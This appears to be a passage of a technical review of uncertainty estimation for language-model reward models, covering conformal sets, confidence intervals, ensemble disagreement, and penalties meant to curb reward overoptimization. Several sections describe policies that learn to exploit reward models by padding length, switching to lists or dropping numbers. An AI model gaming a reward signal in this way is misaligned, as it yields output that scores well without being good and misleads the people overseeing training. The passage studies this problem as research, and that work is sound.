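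E[(Y₁ − p̂)(Y₂ − p̂)] = (p − p̂)².

For a prediction of 0.7, the product is 0.09 if both judges choose A, −0.21 if they split, and 0.49 if both choose B. These average to 0 in the split world, because the prediction is exactly right, and to 0.21 in the unanimous world.

The average product E over held-out pairs gives an interval for new pairs. By Markov's inequality, |p − p̂| exceeds √(E/α) for at most a fraction α of pairs. If E is 0.004, the 90% margin is 0.2, far shorter than the minimum for single labels. Estimating E this precisely takes many labels. With 10,000 double-labeled pairs and predictions near 0.7, its standard error is about 0.002. The margin is also the same for every pair, so it doesn't show which predictions are doubtful.

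### Process reward models can use repeated labels

For mathematical reasoning, repeated labels require only computation. A process reward model scores partial solutions step by step, and developers often read its score as the probability that a language model continuing from that point will reach the correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had a language model finish each partial solution many times and used the share of correct answers as the ground truth. That share is a number, so comparing it with the score gives residuals again.

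Two process reward models, Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM, tended to overestimate the chance of success. The overestimates were larger for weaker language models, and larger on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, than on the more familiar MATH500 set. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all raw scores by one constant, was not enough. Park and colleagues therefore replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and trained it with the pinball loss. This gave a lower calibration error than the other methods they tried.

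They use a low quantile to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

A 99% chance of at least one success takes 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. If a process reward model's estimate of p is 0.5 when the true value is 0.1, the adaptive rule would stop after 7 attempts, which give only a 52% chance of at least one success. With the calibrated estimates, the rule used less computation and kept final-answer accuracy about the same.

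Quantile regression doesn't guarantee coverage without a further correction on held-out data. Park and colleagues also point out that a model that returns the same average for every input can have zero calibration error, so a low error doesn't show that the estimates separate easy problems from hard ones. The target is also narrower than human preference, since it is the success rate of one language model on questions with checkable answers. Nobody can rerun a human judge hundreds of times on the same essay, as they can rerun a model on the same question.

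### Confidence intervals for the reward itself

If a developer is willing to assume a model of how judges choose, standard statistics gives intervals for the reward from single labels. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this for annotators who differ in reliability. Their model is

P(annotator a prefers A) = σ( k(a) · [r(A) − r(B)] ),

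where k(a) is the annotator's reliability. With a reward difference of 1, an annotator with k = 2 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and one with k = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. At k = 0 the choice is random, and a negative k means that the annotator tends to choose the worse response.

The reward is a linear function of fixed features, r = θᵀφ, as in the linear head on frozen embeddings. Reliability is a linear function of characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. The team fixes part of the reliability function in advance, because otherwise doubling every reliability and halving every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged. The loss is convex in the rewards and in the reliabilities separately, but not in both together, so the algorithm alternates between small updates to each.

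Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the estimates are asymptotically normal. As the number of comparisons n grows, the estimation error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution whose covariance can be calculated from the data. The 95% interval for a response's reward is

θ̂ᵀφ ± 1.96 · √(φᵀSφ / n), with S = (I_θθ − I_θk I_kk⁻¹ I_kθ)⁻¹.

The I matrices are blocks of the Fisher information, which is the average curvature of the loss. Without the subtracted term, the formula gives the Laplace variance of a linear head with no penalty. The subtraction widens the interval because the same comparisons are also used to estimate the reliabilities.

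The theorem assumes that the comparisons are independent, that the models for rewards and reliabilities are both correct, that the algorithm starts close to the true parameters, and that the number of features stays fixed as the data grow. It also assumes that the compared responses differ in every direction of feature space. This excludes features that depend only on the prompt, and so fixes the zero point of the rewards, which comparisons alone can't determine.

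The intervals cover well when these assumptions hold. In simulations with three reward parameters and data drawn from the model itself, 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% with 600. The team then trained on PRISM, using 42,306 comparisons made from the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries and 2,048 features from a frozen language model. The true rewards for PRISM are unknown, so this experiment can't test coverage.

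Two published examples show how uninformative the intervals can be. For two film reviews with scores of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183. For two cocktail recipes with scores of 1.445 and −0.101, it runs from 0.384 to 2.708. The margin is about 1.16 in both cases, even though the pairs have little in common.

These margins are probably too wide. The team adds the variances of the two scores because the responses come from different language models. But the uncertainty comes from θ̂, which both scores share, so errors common to the two responses cancel in the difference. A margin of 1.16 implies an average variance of about 0.175 per score. If the errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.9, the correct margin would be 0.37.

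Liu, Lu and Sun also used the lower end of each interval in best-of-n selection, which penalizes uncertain responses. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, served as a proxy for true quality. For n from 20 to 128, its average score for the chosen responses was 0.7% to 2.2% higher than under ordinary selection. Across three variants with other penalties, the cautious version won 12 of 15 comparisons. This suggests that the intervals carry some information about which scores are unreliable, although the gains are small and reported without error bars.

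### Turning label sets into reward sets

*LatentCP-DPO* instead derives a set of possible reward differences from the sets for the next label. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The score of a response is β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt if the policy is optimal. The method trains an initial policy, then uses held-out comparisons to calibrate label sets with a miss rate of γ. For each new pair, it keeps every reward difference that would put the next choice inside the label set with probability at least 1 − γ/α.

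In the main HelpSteer2 experiment, α is 0.30 and γ is 0.04, so γ/α is 0.133. If the label set is {A}, the method keeps every difference for which judges prefer A at least 86.7% of the time, which means every difference of 1.87 or more. If the set contains both responses, the method keeps every possible difference. It therefore gives either a lower limit on how much better one response is or no information, and never a short interval around an estimate.

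The coverage guarantee also follows from Markov's inequality. The label sets miss at most 4% of choices on average, so at most 30% of pairs can have more than a 13.3% chance of a miss. The set contains the true reward difference for all other pairs, so coverage is at least 70%. The guarantee requires exchangeable pairs, independent choices and a correct Bradley–Terry model. If the true choice probabilities differ from the model's by Δ on average, the limit on the share of reward differences missed rises from α to α(1 + Δ/γ), where α = 30% and γ = 4%. An average error of four percentage points would double the limit to 60%.

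This guarantee can also hold when many of the label sets are uninformative. If the sets for 70% of the pairs contain both responses, coverage is at least 70% even if all the other sets are wrong.

Liu, Xu and colleagues checked coverage by assigning made-up rewards to real responses. They took prompts with six responses each from the Nectar data set and generated rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses. With a target of 70%, the reward sets covered the assigned rewards 97.5% of the time. Coverage stayed near 98% when the team randomly swapped neighboring responses in 10% of the rankings. The 90% sets for the ranking contained an average of about 53 of the 720 possible orders.

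With Nectar's actual GPT-4 rankings, sets at nearly the same level contained about 437 of the 720 orders. The assigned rewards were much easier to predict than real preferences, so good coverage in that test is little indication of how informative the sets would be in practice.

The team trains the final policy against the worst case in each reward set. When a label set contains one response, the best policy gives that response a preference probability of 86.7% instead of pushing it toward 100%. When the set contains both responses, the best probability is 50%. Worst-case training helped most with noisy labels. When the team flipped 20% of the HelpSteer2 labels, accuracy on clean test labels stayed near 57.4% between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, while ordinary DPO fell from 57.1% to 54.1%. On Nectar, the two methods were nearly equal, at 66.6% and 66.5%. The team also proves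 that worst-case training can leave a bias in the policy that more unlabeled training data won't remove.

### Calibrating the answers instead of the preferences

In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) calibrate the reliability of the answers that a judge compares. They sample several answers to the same prompt and give an answer a better score if it appears often and resembles the most common one. Using 100 calibration examples from each data set, they build sets that are meant to contain a correct answer 50% and 80% of the time. They then weight each comparison in training by which sets its two answers belong to.

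The method raised average quality modestly, by 0.31 to 1.62 points on a 100-point scale, compared with ordinary training across three data sets and three language models. GPT-4 and the AlpacaFarm simulator supplied the preferences, and GPT-4o graded the results. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the sets contained a correct answer. With only 100 calibration examples, the actual coverage of an 80% set could easily be 72% or 88%.

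A comparison between two reliable answers can also be unreliable. Two common answers may be equally good, in which case a judge's choice between them is close to a coin flip. A common answer and a strange one may be very easy to compare. In the LatentCP-DPO paper's Nectar experiment, an adapted version of the method had an accuracy of 66.5%, the same as DPO without weights.

### When a stand-in supplies the reward

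Developers can compute ordinary residuals by using a numeric score in place of the unobserved reward. UARM does this with ratings. PRISM also contains ratings, so a developer could build intervals for those directly instead of converting them into comparisons, although people may use the rating scale differently. A stronger reward model such as Eurus-RM-7B can score any number of responses, which makes it easy to get data for held-out calibration.

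When a stronger model's scores stand in for human scores, the interval covers the stronger model's score. Suppose the stronger model and the reward model both overrate long, padded answers by three points. Their scores agree, so the residuals are small, and a 90% interval can contain the stronger model's score 90% of the time while missing the score people would give to nearly every padded answer.

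## Does disagreement among several reward models show where they are wrong?

Disagreement among reward models reveals some of their errors, but not the ones they share. Ensembles are the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, partly because they need only comparisons, not ratings or residuals. If the members disagree about which of two responses is better, some of them must be wrong, but even when they agree, they may all be wrong.

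### How developers make the members differ

The ensembles that need the least compute share almost all their weights. Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, gets its spread from repeated predictions by one trained model. Training several small networks, or heads, on the embeddings of one frozen language model also takes little compute. One ensemble in *RewardUQ* has 20 such heads, each with two layers of 128 units. LoRA ensembles change the language model itself by giving each member its own small set of added weights. *RewardUQ* uses eight such members.

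A developer with more compute can fine-tune the whole language model several times, starting each run with a different random final layer. Pretraining several language models separately and turning each one into a reward model takes the most compute.

Ensemble members can also train on different data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, separately for each member, so each member trained on about half of the comparisons, each counted twice. If the data were ratings instead of comparisons, such an ensemble could also supply the leave-one-out predictions for the jackknife+-after-bootstrap.

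Random starting weights matter most where the training data don't determine the score. Suppose a reward model is a linear function of a response's length and its number of tables, and no training comparison involves tables. Every ensemble member learns nearly the same weight for length, but the weight for tables keeps its random starting value. If that weight is −0.3, −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 in five members, adding ten tables to a response changes its score by −3 to +4 points, depending on the member. This spread correctly shows that the data contain no information about tables.

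*RewardUQ* strengthens this effect by penalizing heads for moving away from their starting weights, so they stay different unless training on the data brings them together. But if all five members start from one pretrained model whose weight for tables is 0.4, training doesn't change that weight, and every member adds four points for the ten tables. The spread is then zero, even though the data are as uninformative as before.

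### Why the scores need centering

If the K members give a response the scores r₁, …, r_K, the usual estimates of its reward and uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation:

r̄ = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ and u = √( Σₖ (rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1) ).

The standard deviation can be large just because the members' scores have different zero points, since comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Suppose three members score response A at 2, 5 and 11 and response B at 1, 4 and 10. All three score A one point higher than B, yet the standard deviation of each response's scores is 4.6.

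Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt removes the problem. In the example, every member then gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of −0.5, and the spread is zero. The subtraction has to be done prompt by prompt, because a member's zero point can shift from one prompt to the next. *RewardUQ* instead adds a term to the training loss,

(γ/n) Σᵢ (r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) + r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))²,

which pulls the two scores in each training pair toward opposite sides of zero. It describes this step as crucial but often overlooked. However, when the team tuned the ensembles of heads on ten base models, the best setting for three of them was γ = 0, which means no centering.

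Measurements from real reward models show how much the zero point matters. For *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), the same researchers compared the variance of ten models' raw scores with the variance of the difference in score between the better and the worse response. They did this for the four categories of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20.

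| Category | Raw score, mean variance | Difference, mean variance | Difference, median variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If the reward models' deviations from the ensemble average were unrelated across the two responses, the variance of the score difference would be about twice that of a single score. On reasoning prompts it is about one-fiftieth that of a single score, so nearly all the disagreement in the raw scores is irrelevant to the choice between the responses. The models look more uncertain on Reasoning than on Chat if judged by raw scores, but they agree far more closely on Reasoning about the difference between the two responses.

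The remaining disagreement is uneven across pairs. On Chat-Hard, the mean variance of the difference is more than three times the median, so a minority of pairs accounts for much of the disagreement. A local measure of uncertainty has to vary in this way, but the variation is useful only if the models are also wrong more often on the pairs where they disagree most, which these figures don't test.

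### Errors that every member makes

Suppose the scores are centered, and write member k's score as

rₖ = q + c + uₖ,

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all the members share, and uₖ is member k's own error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this split to compare the errors that averaging removes with the errors that disagreement measures. If c and all the uₖ are independent and average zero, the error of the mean score has variance

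Var(c) + Var(u)/K,

while the squared standard deviation of the members' scores is Var(u) on average. The shared error cancels out of the spread completely.

Adding members reduces only the individual part of the error. If Var(c) and Var(u) are both 1, the variance of the ensemble mean's error falls from 2 with one member to 1.2 with five and 1.01 with a hundred. A developer who treated the hundred members as independent would divide their standard deviation by √100 and report a standard error of 0.1, when the mean is typically wrong by about 1.

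The earlier 900-word answer deserves a 3 but gets a 9 from a model that has learned to reward length. Five members trained on the same data might score it 8.8, 8.8, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.3. Their standard deviation is only 0.2, but their mean is six points too high. For another response that deserves a 5, they might give 3.5, 4.4, 4.5, 6.2 and 6.4, which have a standard deviation of 1.3 even though their mean is exactly right.

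No other calculation from the scores can find the shared error. If the long answer really deserved a 9, its shared error would be 0 instead of 6, and the five scores would not change. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, for any set of scores, some of the shared error can be reassigned to true quality without changing any score. Separating the two requires further assumptions or outside evidence, such as new human ratings or a program that checks the answer.

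Banerjee and colleagues take the second approach, modeling the estimated reward as the true reward plus noise that averages zero. This assumes that there is no error that every training run repeats.

#### How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

If the members' errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, an ensemble of K members reduces error as much as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

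independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated this number for panels drawn from five learned judges in three model families, and got about 1.5 for four judges. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

The estimate may be too low because it relies on errors measured against another learned model's scores. Any error in that reference model looks like an error that the whole panel shares. If four judges' errors were independent and as large on average as the reference model's, the formula would give 1.6, close to the reported number, instead of 4.

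Using two reference models with independent errors would correct for this. Afrin and Shihab tried two from different families, but the models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Because the references disagree so much, the size of the shared error on open-ended prompts remains unclear.

Disagreement could still be useful despite shared errors. On responses unlike the training data, the models might make both large shared errors and large individual ones. In that case, a wide spread would be a sign of both. Whether this happens has to be tested empirically.

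### Gleave and Irving's test on summaries

Gleave and Irving ran the first direct test on language reward models. They trained an ensemble on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained 417-million-parameter language model with a new random final layer. They then fine-tuned all of the member's parameters, with each comparison randomly dropped or counted twice.

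If disagreement shows where a model lacks data, labeling the comparisons with the most disagreement should improve it faster than labeling random ones. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of 92,858 and revealed the human label for the one it rated most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing:

- the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%;
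- the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most;
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly chosen member.

None of them did significantly better than random choice over five training seeds. The same was true with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries.

The first rule failed because it can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so it uses labels on pairs that people would disagree about anyway. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, but calibration concerns total uncertainty. The second rule was supposed to avoid this problem by using only the disagreement between ensemble members. A similar rule had reduced the number of labels needed in about three-quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2017.

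#### Comparing disagreement with known errors

The result may have come from poor uncertainty estimates, a poor rule for using them, or a pool in which every comparison was about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human labels and used its predicted probabilities to generate new labels, so they knew the exact probability behind each one. They trained ensembles on part of the new data and measured the error on each test comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

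The rank correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Larger language models did modestly better. The random 0-or-2 weights seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant at any of the three model sizes. The number of members mattered more.

Gleave and Irving conclude that the uncertainty estimates are poor, since a correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variance. But even a perfect estimate would not give a correlation near 1, because it predicts only the likely size of an error, and a response with high uncertainty can still get an accurate score by luck. Suppose there is no shared error, individual errors are normally distributed, and their typical size is within a factor of 1.65 of the median for about two-thirds of comparisons. By a rough calculation, the correlation would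 then be between 0.25 and 0.3 with three ensemble members and about 0.4 with 42.

These numbers are close to the measured ones, so the low correlation could mean that uncertainty differed little from one comparison to the next, rather than that the members shared their errors. That would also explain why choosing comparisons by disagreement didn't help. Either way, disagreement was of little practical use on this task.

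The test was also lenient because the oracle, like the ensemble, learned from human comparisons. If both overrated the same kind of summary, the test counted the ensemble as correct.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps each member close to that model, which also limits how much the members can differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead. They also extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough, but adding members would help only if the remaining problem is noise in the spread. In the rough calculation above, 42 members already come close to the highest possible correlation, and no number of members would reveal an error they all share.

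### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* tests newer and much larger models. It compares ensembles of heads, LoRA ensembles, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head, which uses the Laplace variance of a single linear head instead of several models. The dropout method uses a policy trained with DPO and computes rewards from the policy's probabilities.

The team started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. They then trained these models on three data sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. LoRA ensembles and dropout took too much compute for models above 4 billion parameters.

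Each method gives a response the interval r ± βu. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. The worst outcome is a prediction that is confident and wrong, because a developer would have no reason to check it. Let w be the share of comparisons that the model gets right, CT the share that are confident and right, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

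CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Suppose a model gets 80% of comparisons right and is confident about half of its correct predictions but only a fifth of its wrong ones. Then CT is 0.40, CF is 0.04 and the score is 0.37. If the same model reported no uncertainty, it would be confident about everything, and its score would rise to 0.40. A high score can therefore come from accurate predictions instead of useful uncertainty estimates. The team partly guards against this by first rejecting settings with poor calibration, but the calibration test for the intervals only penalizes bounds that are too tight on average. Bounds that fail to single out the wrong predictions can still pass.

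No method scored highest in every setting. The Bayesian linear head did best in most, but ensembles of heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model had the largest effect. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When all methods started from general Qwen3 models, LoRA ensembles and dropout did better than the frozen methods. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident, correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident mistakes fell.

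The Skywork models did better partly because they got more comparisons right, which raises the ranking score even if the uncertainty estimates are no better. Starting from a reward model also gives every ensemble member the mistakes that model has learned. The frozen-model methods can't correct mistakes in the embeddings, and all the heads in an ensemble receive the same embeddings.

Interval width also affects the ranking. The team set β to 2 for ensembles of heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. They also simplified the Bayesian head's Hessian by dropping the factor p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. If the penalty on large weights is small, this cuts the standard deviation by at least half, so the Bayesian intervals are at most a quarter as wide as the full Laplace formula would give with β = 1. Narrower intervals make it easier for a prediction to count as confident.

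*RewardUQ* shows which methods combine accuracy and confidence well on a standard benchmark. Unlike Gleave and Irving, it doesn't report how strongly disagreement correlates with error. The closest evidence for a recent model comes from the UARM experiments described earlier, where R² was only modestly higher on the half of the responses with the least ensemble disagreement than on a random half.

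### What members inherit from the same language model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on the same language model share tendencies. They studied ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, using prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer, so the results don't depend on a sample of responses.

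Gemma-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and Llama-based ones to words about individual achievement and freedom. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring answers for the Gemma group concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For the Llama group, 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement. Before any reward training, the language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

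The team trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same 77,000 comparisons with identical settings, to rule out differences in the preference data. The gap narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With another data set, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, but that many did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. Another pair of reward models, trained by a method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

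Ensemble members that all start from Llama will share most of this tendency, so the spread of their scores will mostly not reflect it. Adding members based on Gemma would turn part of the shared error into disagreement. This fits a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), which Afrin and Shihab summarize, that ensembles benefit more from differences introduced before reward training than from differences introduced only during it. Disagreement between the Llama and Gemma members still wouldn't show which group is closer to human judgments, and people also differ on whether love or freedom matters more.

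Starting from different pretrained models doesn't help with errors that come from the comparisons. If judges in the training data consistently chose longer answers, members based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen can all learn to overrate length. Many pretrained models may also share some tendencies because their training text overlaps.

A developer can look for a suspected bias by testing each reward model separately. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this for writing style in five reward models. It takes 2,400 prompts with two responses each and measures how much more probable each response is under one language model than under a panel of others. It then correlates this measure with the reward. If the correlation is positive in every member of an ensemble, averaging the scores will preserve it, and the spread of the scores won't reveal it. Deciding whether the correlation is an error requires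 human ratings, because a language model with a recognizable style may also write better answers.

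## Does penalizing disagreement stop a policy from exploiting the reward model?

Penalizing disagreement can delay or prevent overoptimization when the members of an ensemble make different mistakes. It can't help with mistakes they all make. In most experiments, averaging the members' scores without a penalty gives much of the benefit.

### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble gives each response several scores, but best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning need a single number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to get one from the scores r₁, …, r_K:

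- the mean, r̄;
- the worst case, which is the minimum of the K scores;
- the mean minus a variance penalty, r̄ − λs², where s² is the average of (rₖ − r̄)² and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble give a padded response a score of 2, and the other two give it −3. The mean rule scores the response 1, the minimum rule scores it −3, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 scores it −1, because the variance is 4. If all ten members give a plain response 0.5, all three rules score it 0.5. Best-of-2 selection therefore picks the padded response under the mean and the plain one under the other two rules. Picking the plain response is an improvement only if the two members that gave the padded response −3 are right.

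Coste and colleagues reason that the minimum score can't be too high as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. By contrast, if one member of five overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2. But the minimum penalizes disagreement more heavily as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score is on average 0.85 below the mean with three members and 1.54 below it with ten.

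The minimum and the variance penalty also need centered scores, which the mean does not. If one ensemble member scores every response to a prompt five points lower than the others do, that member will usually determine the minimum.

### One formula behind all three rules

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived the three rules from a single formula. They treat the reward as uncertain, with each member's score as an equally likely value. An imaginary adversary then shifts probability toward the low scores to make the expected reward as small as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities Q and the original ones p. The reward in this worst case is

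min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each score r by a factor proportional to exp(−r/β). For the padded response, β = 1 raises the combined probability of the two low scores from 20% to 97%. Setting β = 10 penalizes shifts in probability more heavily, so the combined probability rises only to 29%.

As β grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as β shrinks toward zero, it approaches the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The padded response's scores aren't normally distributed, so the variance penalty only approximates the formula:

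| β | −β log E[exp(−r/β)] | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −3.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −19.00 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives −19, although no member gave the response less than −3.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference, though they note that the two can differ. With the same value, λ would not need tuning, but the disagreement penalty could become extreme. With β = 0.01, λ would be 50, compared with 0.1 in one of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments.

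Uncertainty alone also doesn't imply that the reward should be lower; the penalty comes from a decision to guard against bad cases. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian calculation, which averages over the possible rewards without an adversary, gives β log E[exp(r/β)]. This is never below the mean, and for the padded response with β = 1 it is 1.78.

Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the estimate is √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. With five, the estimate has a 9% chance of being less than a quarter of the true variance. In best-of-64 selection, some candidates may therefore look much more certain than they are, and the penalty gives those candidates an advantage. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because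 the formula's other terms are even harder to estimate.

### A favorable test with simulated judges

Coste and colleagues used the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. The main experiments used an ensemble of five 44-million-parameter reward models. All five learned from the same data, covering 46,000 prompts, and differed only in random seed. They also repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human judges.

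The best-of-n experiments used values of n up to 12,500. Using an ensemble instead of a single reward model raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance led to none in these experiments.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a KL penalty of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower.

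The variance penalty also kept the policy closer to responses on which the ensemble members agreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but rose only about 20% with the penalty. Most of the tested values of λ worked well, and four members did about as well as five. The conservative rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

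This design favors ensembles more than real judgments would. Random label flips don't favor any kind of response, so they don't teach every member the same bias, whereas judges' preference for longer answers can. The gold model is also correct by definition, so the experiment can't include judges' mistakes. The five members started from the same language model and could share other errors, but with the conservative rules those errors weren't large enough to cause overoptimization in best-of-n.

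### A less favorable test with human preferences

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained some reward models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of an assistant's answers, and others to judge whether news summaries were factually consistent with their sources.

The team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task. A "pretrain ensemble" has five reward models, each from a different pretraining run, while a "finetune ensemble" has five from the same pretraining run.

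On familiar data, all 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy. Their scores differed more on responses that one of them had selected. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under models from other runs, but scoring with models from the same run revealed only about half of that loss.

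The table shows how the largest models performed in best-of-n selection. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the policy before optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the scores instead of a multiple of the variance.

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
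| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Finetune ensemble, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean − standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean did best in every group, so penalizing disagreement did not improve on averaging here. On the summaries, using different pretraining runs helped more than any change of rule. The conservative rules did slightly better only for summaries with smaller reward models.

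Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and revealed clearer failures. The next table shows the average score the larger model gave the assistant's answers when the ensemble used the smallest reward models (220 million parameters). Halving the KL penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| Reward | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
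| Finetune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean − standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean − standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every score fell, so no ensemble prevented overoptimization. The pretrain ensemble's mean fell least. Subtracting the standard deviation slightly reduced the finetune ensemble's drop but made the pretrain ensemble's drop about twice as large. These scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

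#### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific ways the policies had learned to exploit pretrain ensembles. In the human comparisons for the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to contradict the source.

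Policies trained on individual ensemble members mostly learned to exploit them in the same ways. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles can represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that optimization moves a policy toward responses where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their scores differ little on those responses, so the penalty for disagreement is small.

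The evidence is less complete for lists than for length. The policies in these tests trained on the ensemble's mean, and lists came to make up about half of all answers with only three of the five individual members. If the other two score lists lower, using the ensemble's minimum might have reduced this exploit.

The choice of evaluator also affected how much exploitation the team detected. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. When the team instead evaluated with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, they found more cases where further optimization lowered the win rate.

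### Later tests of the same question

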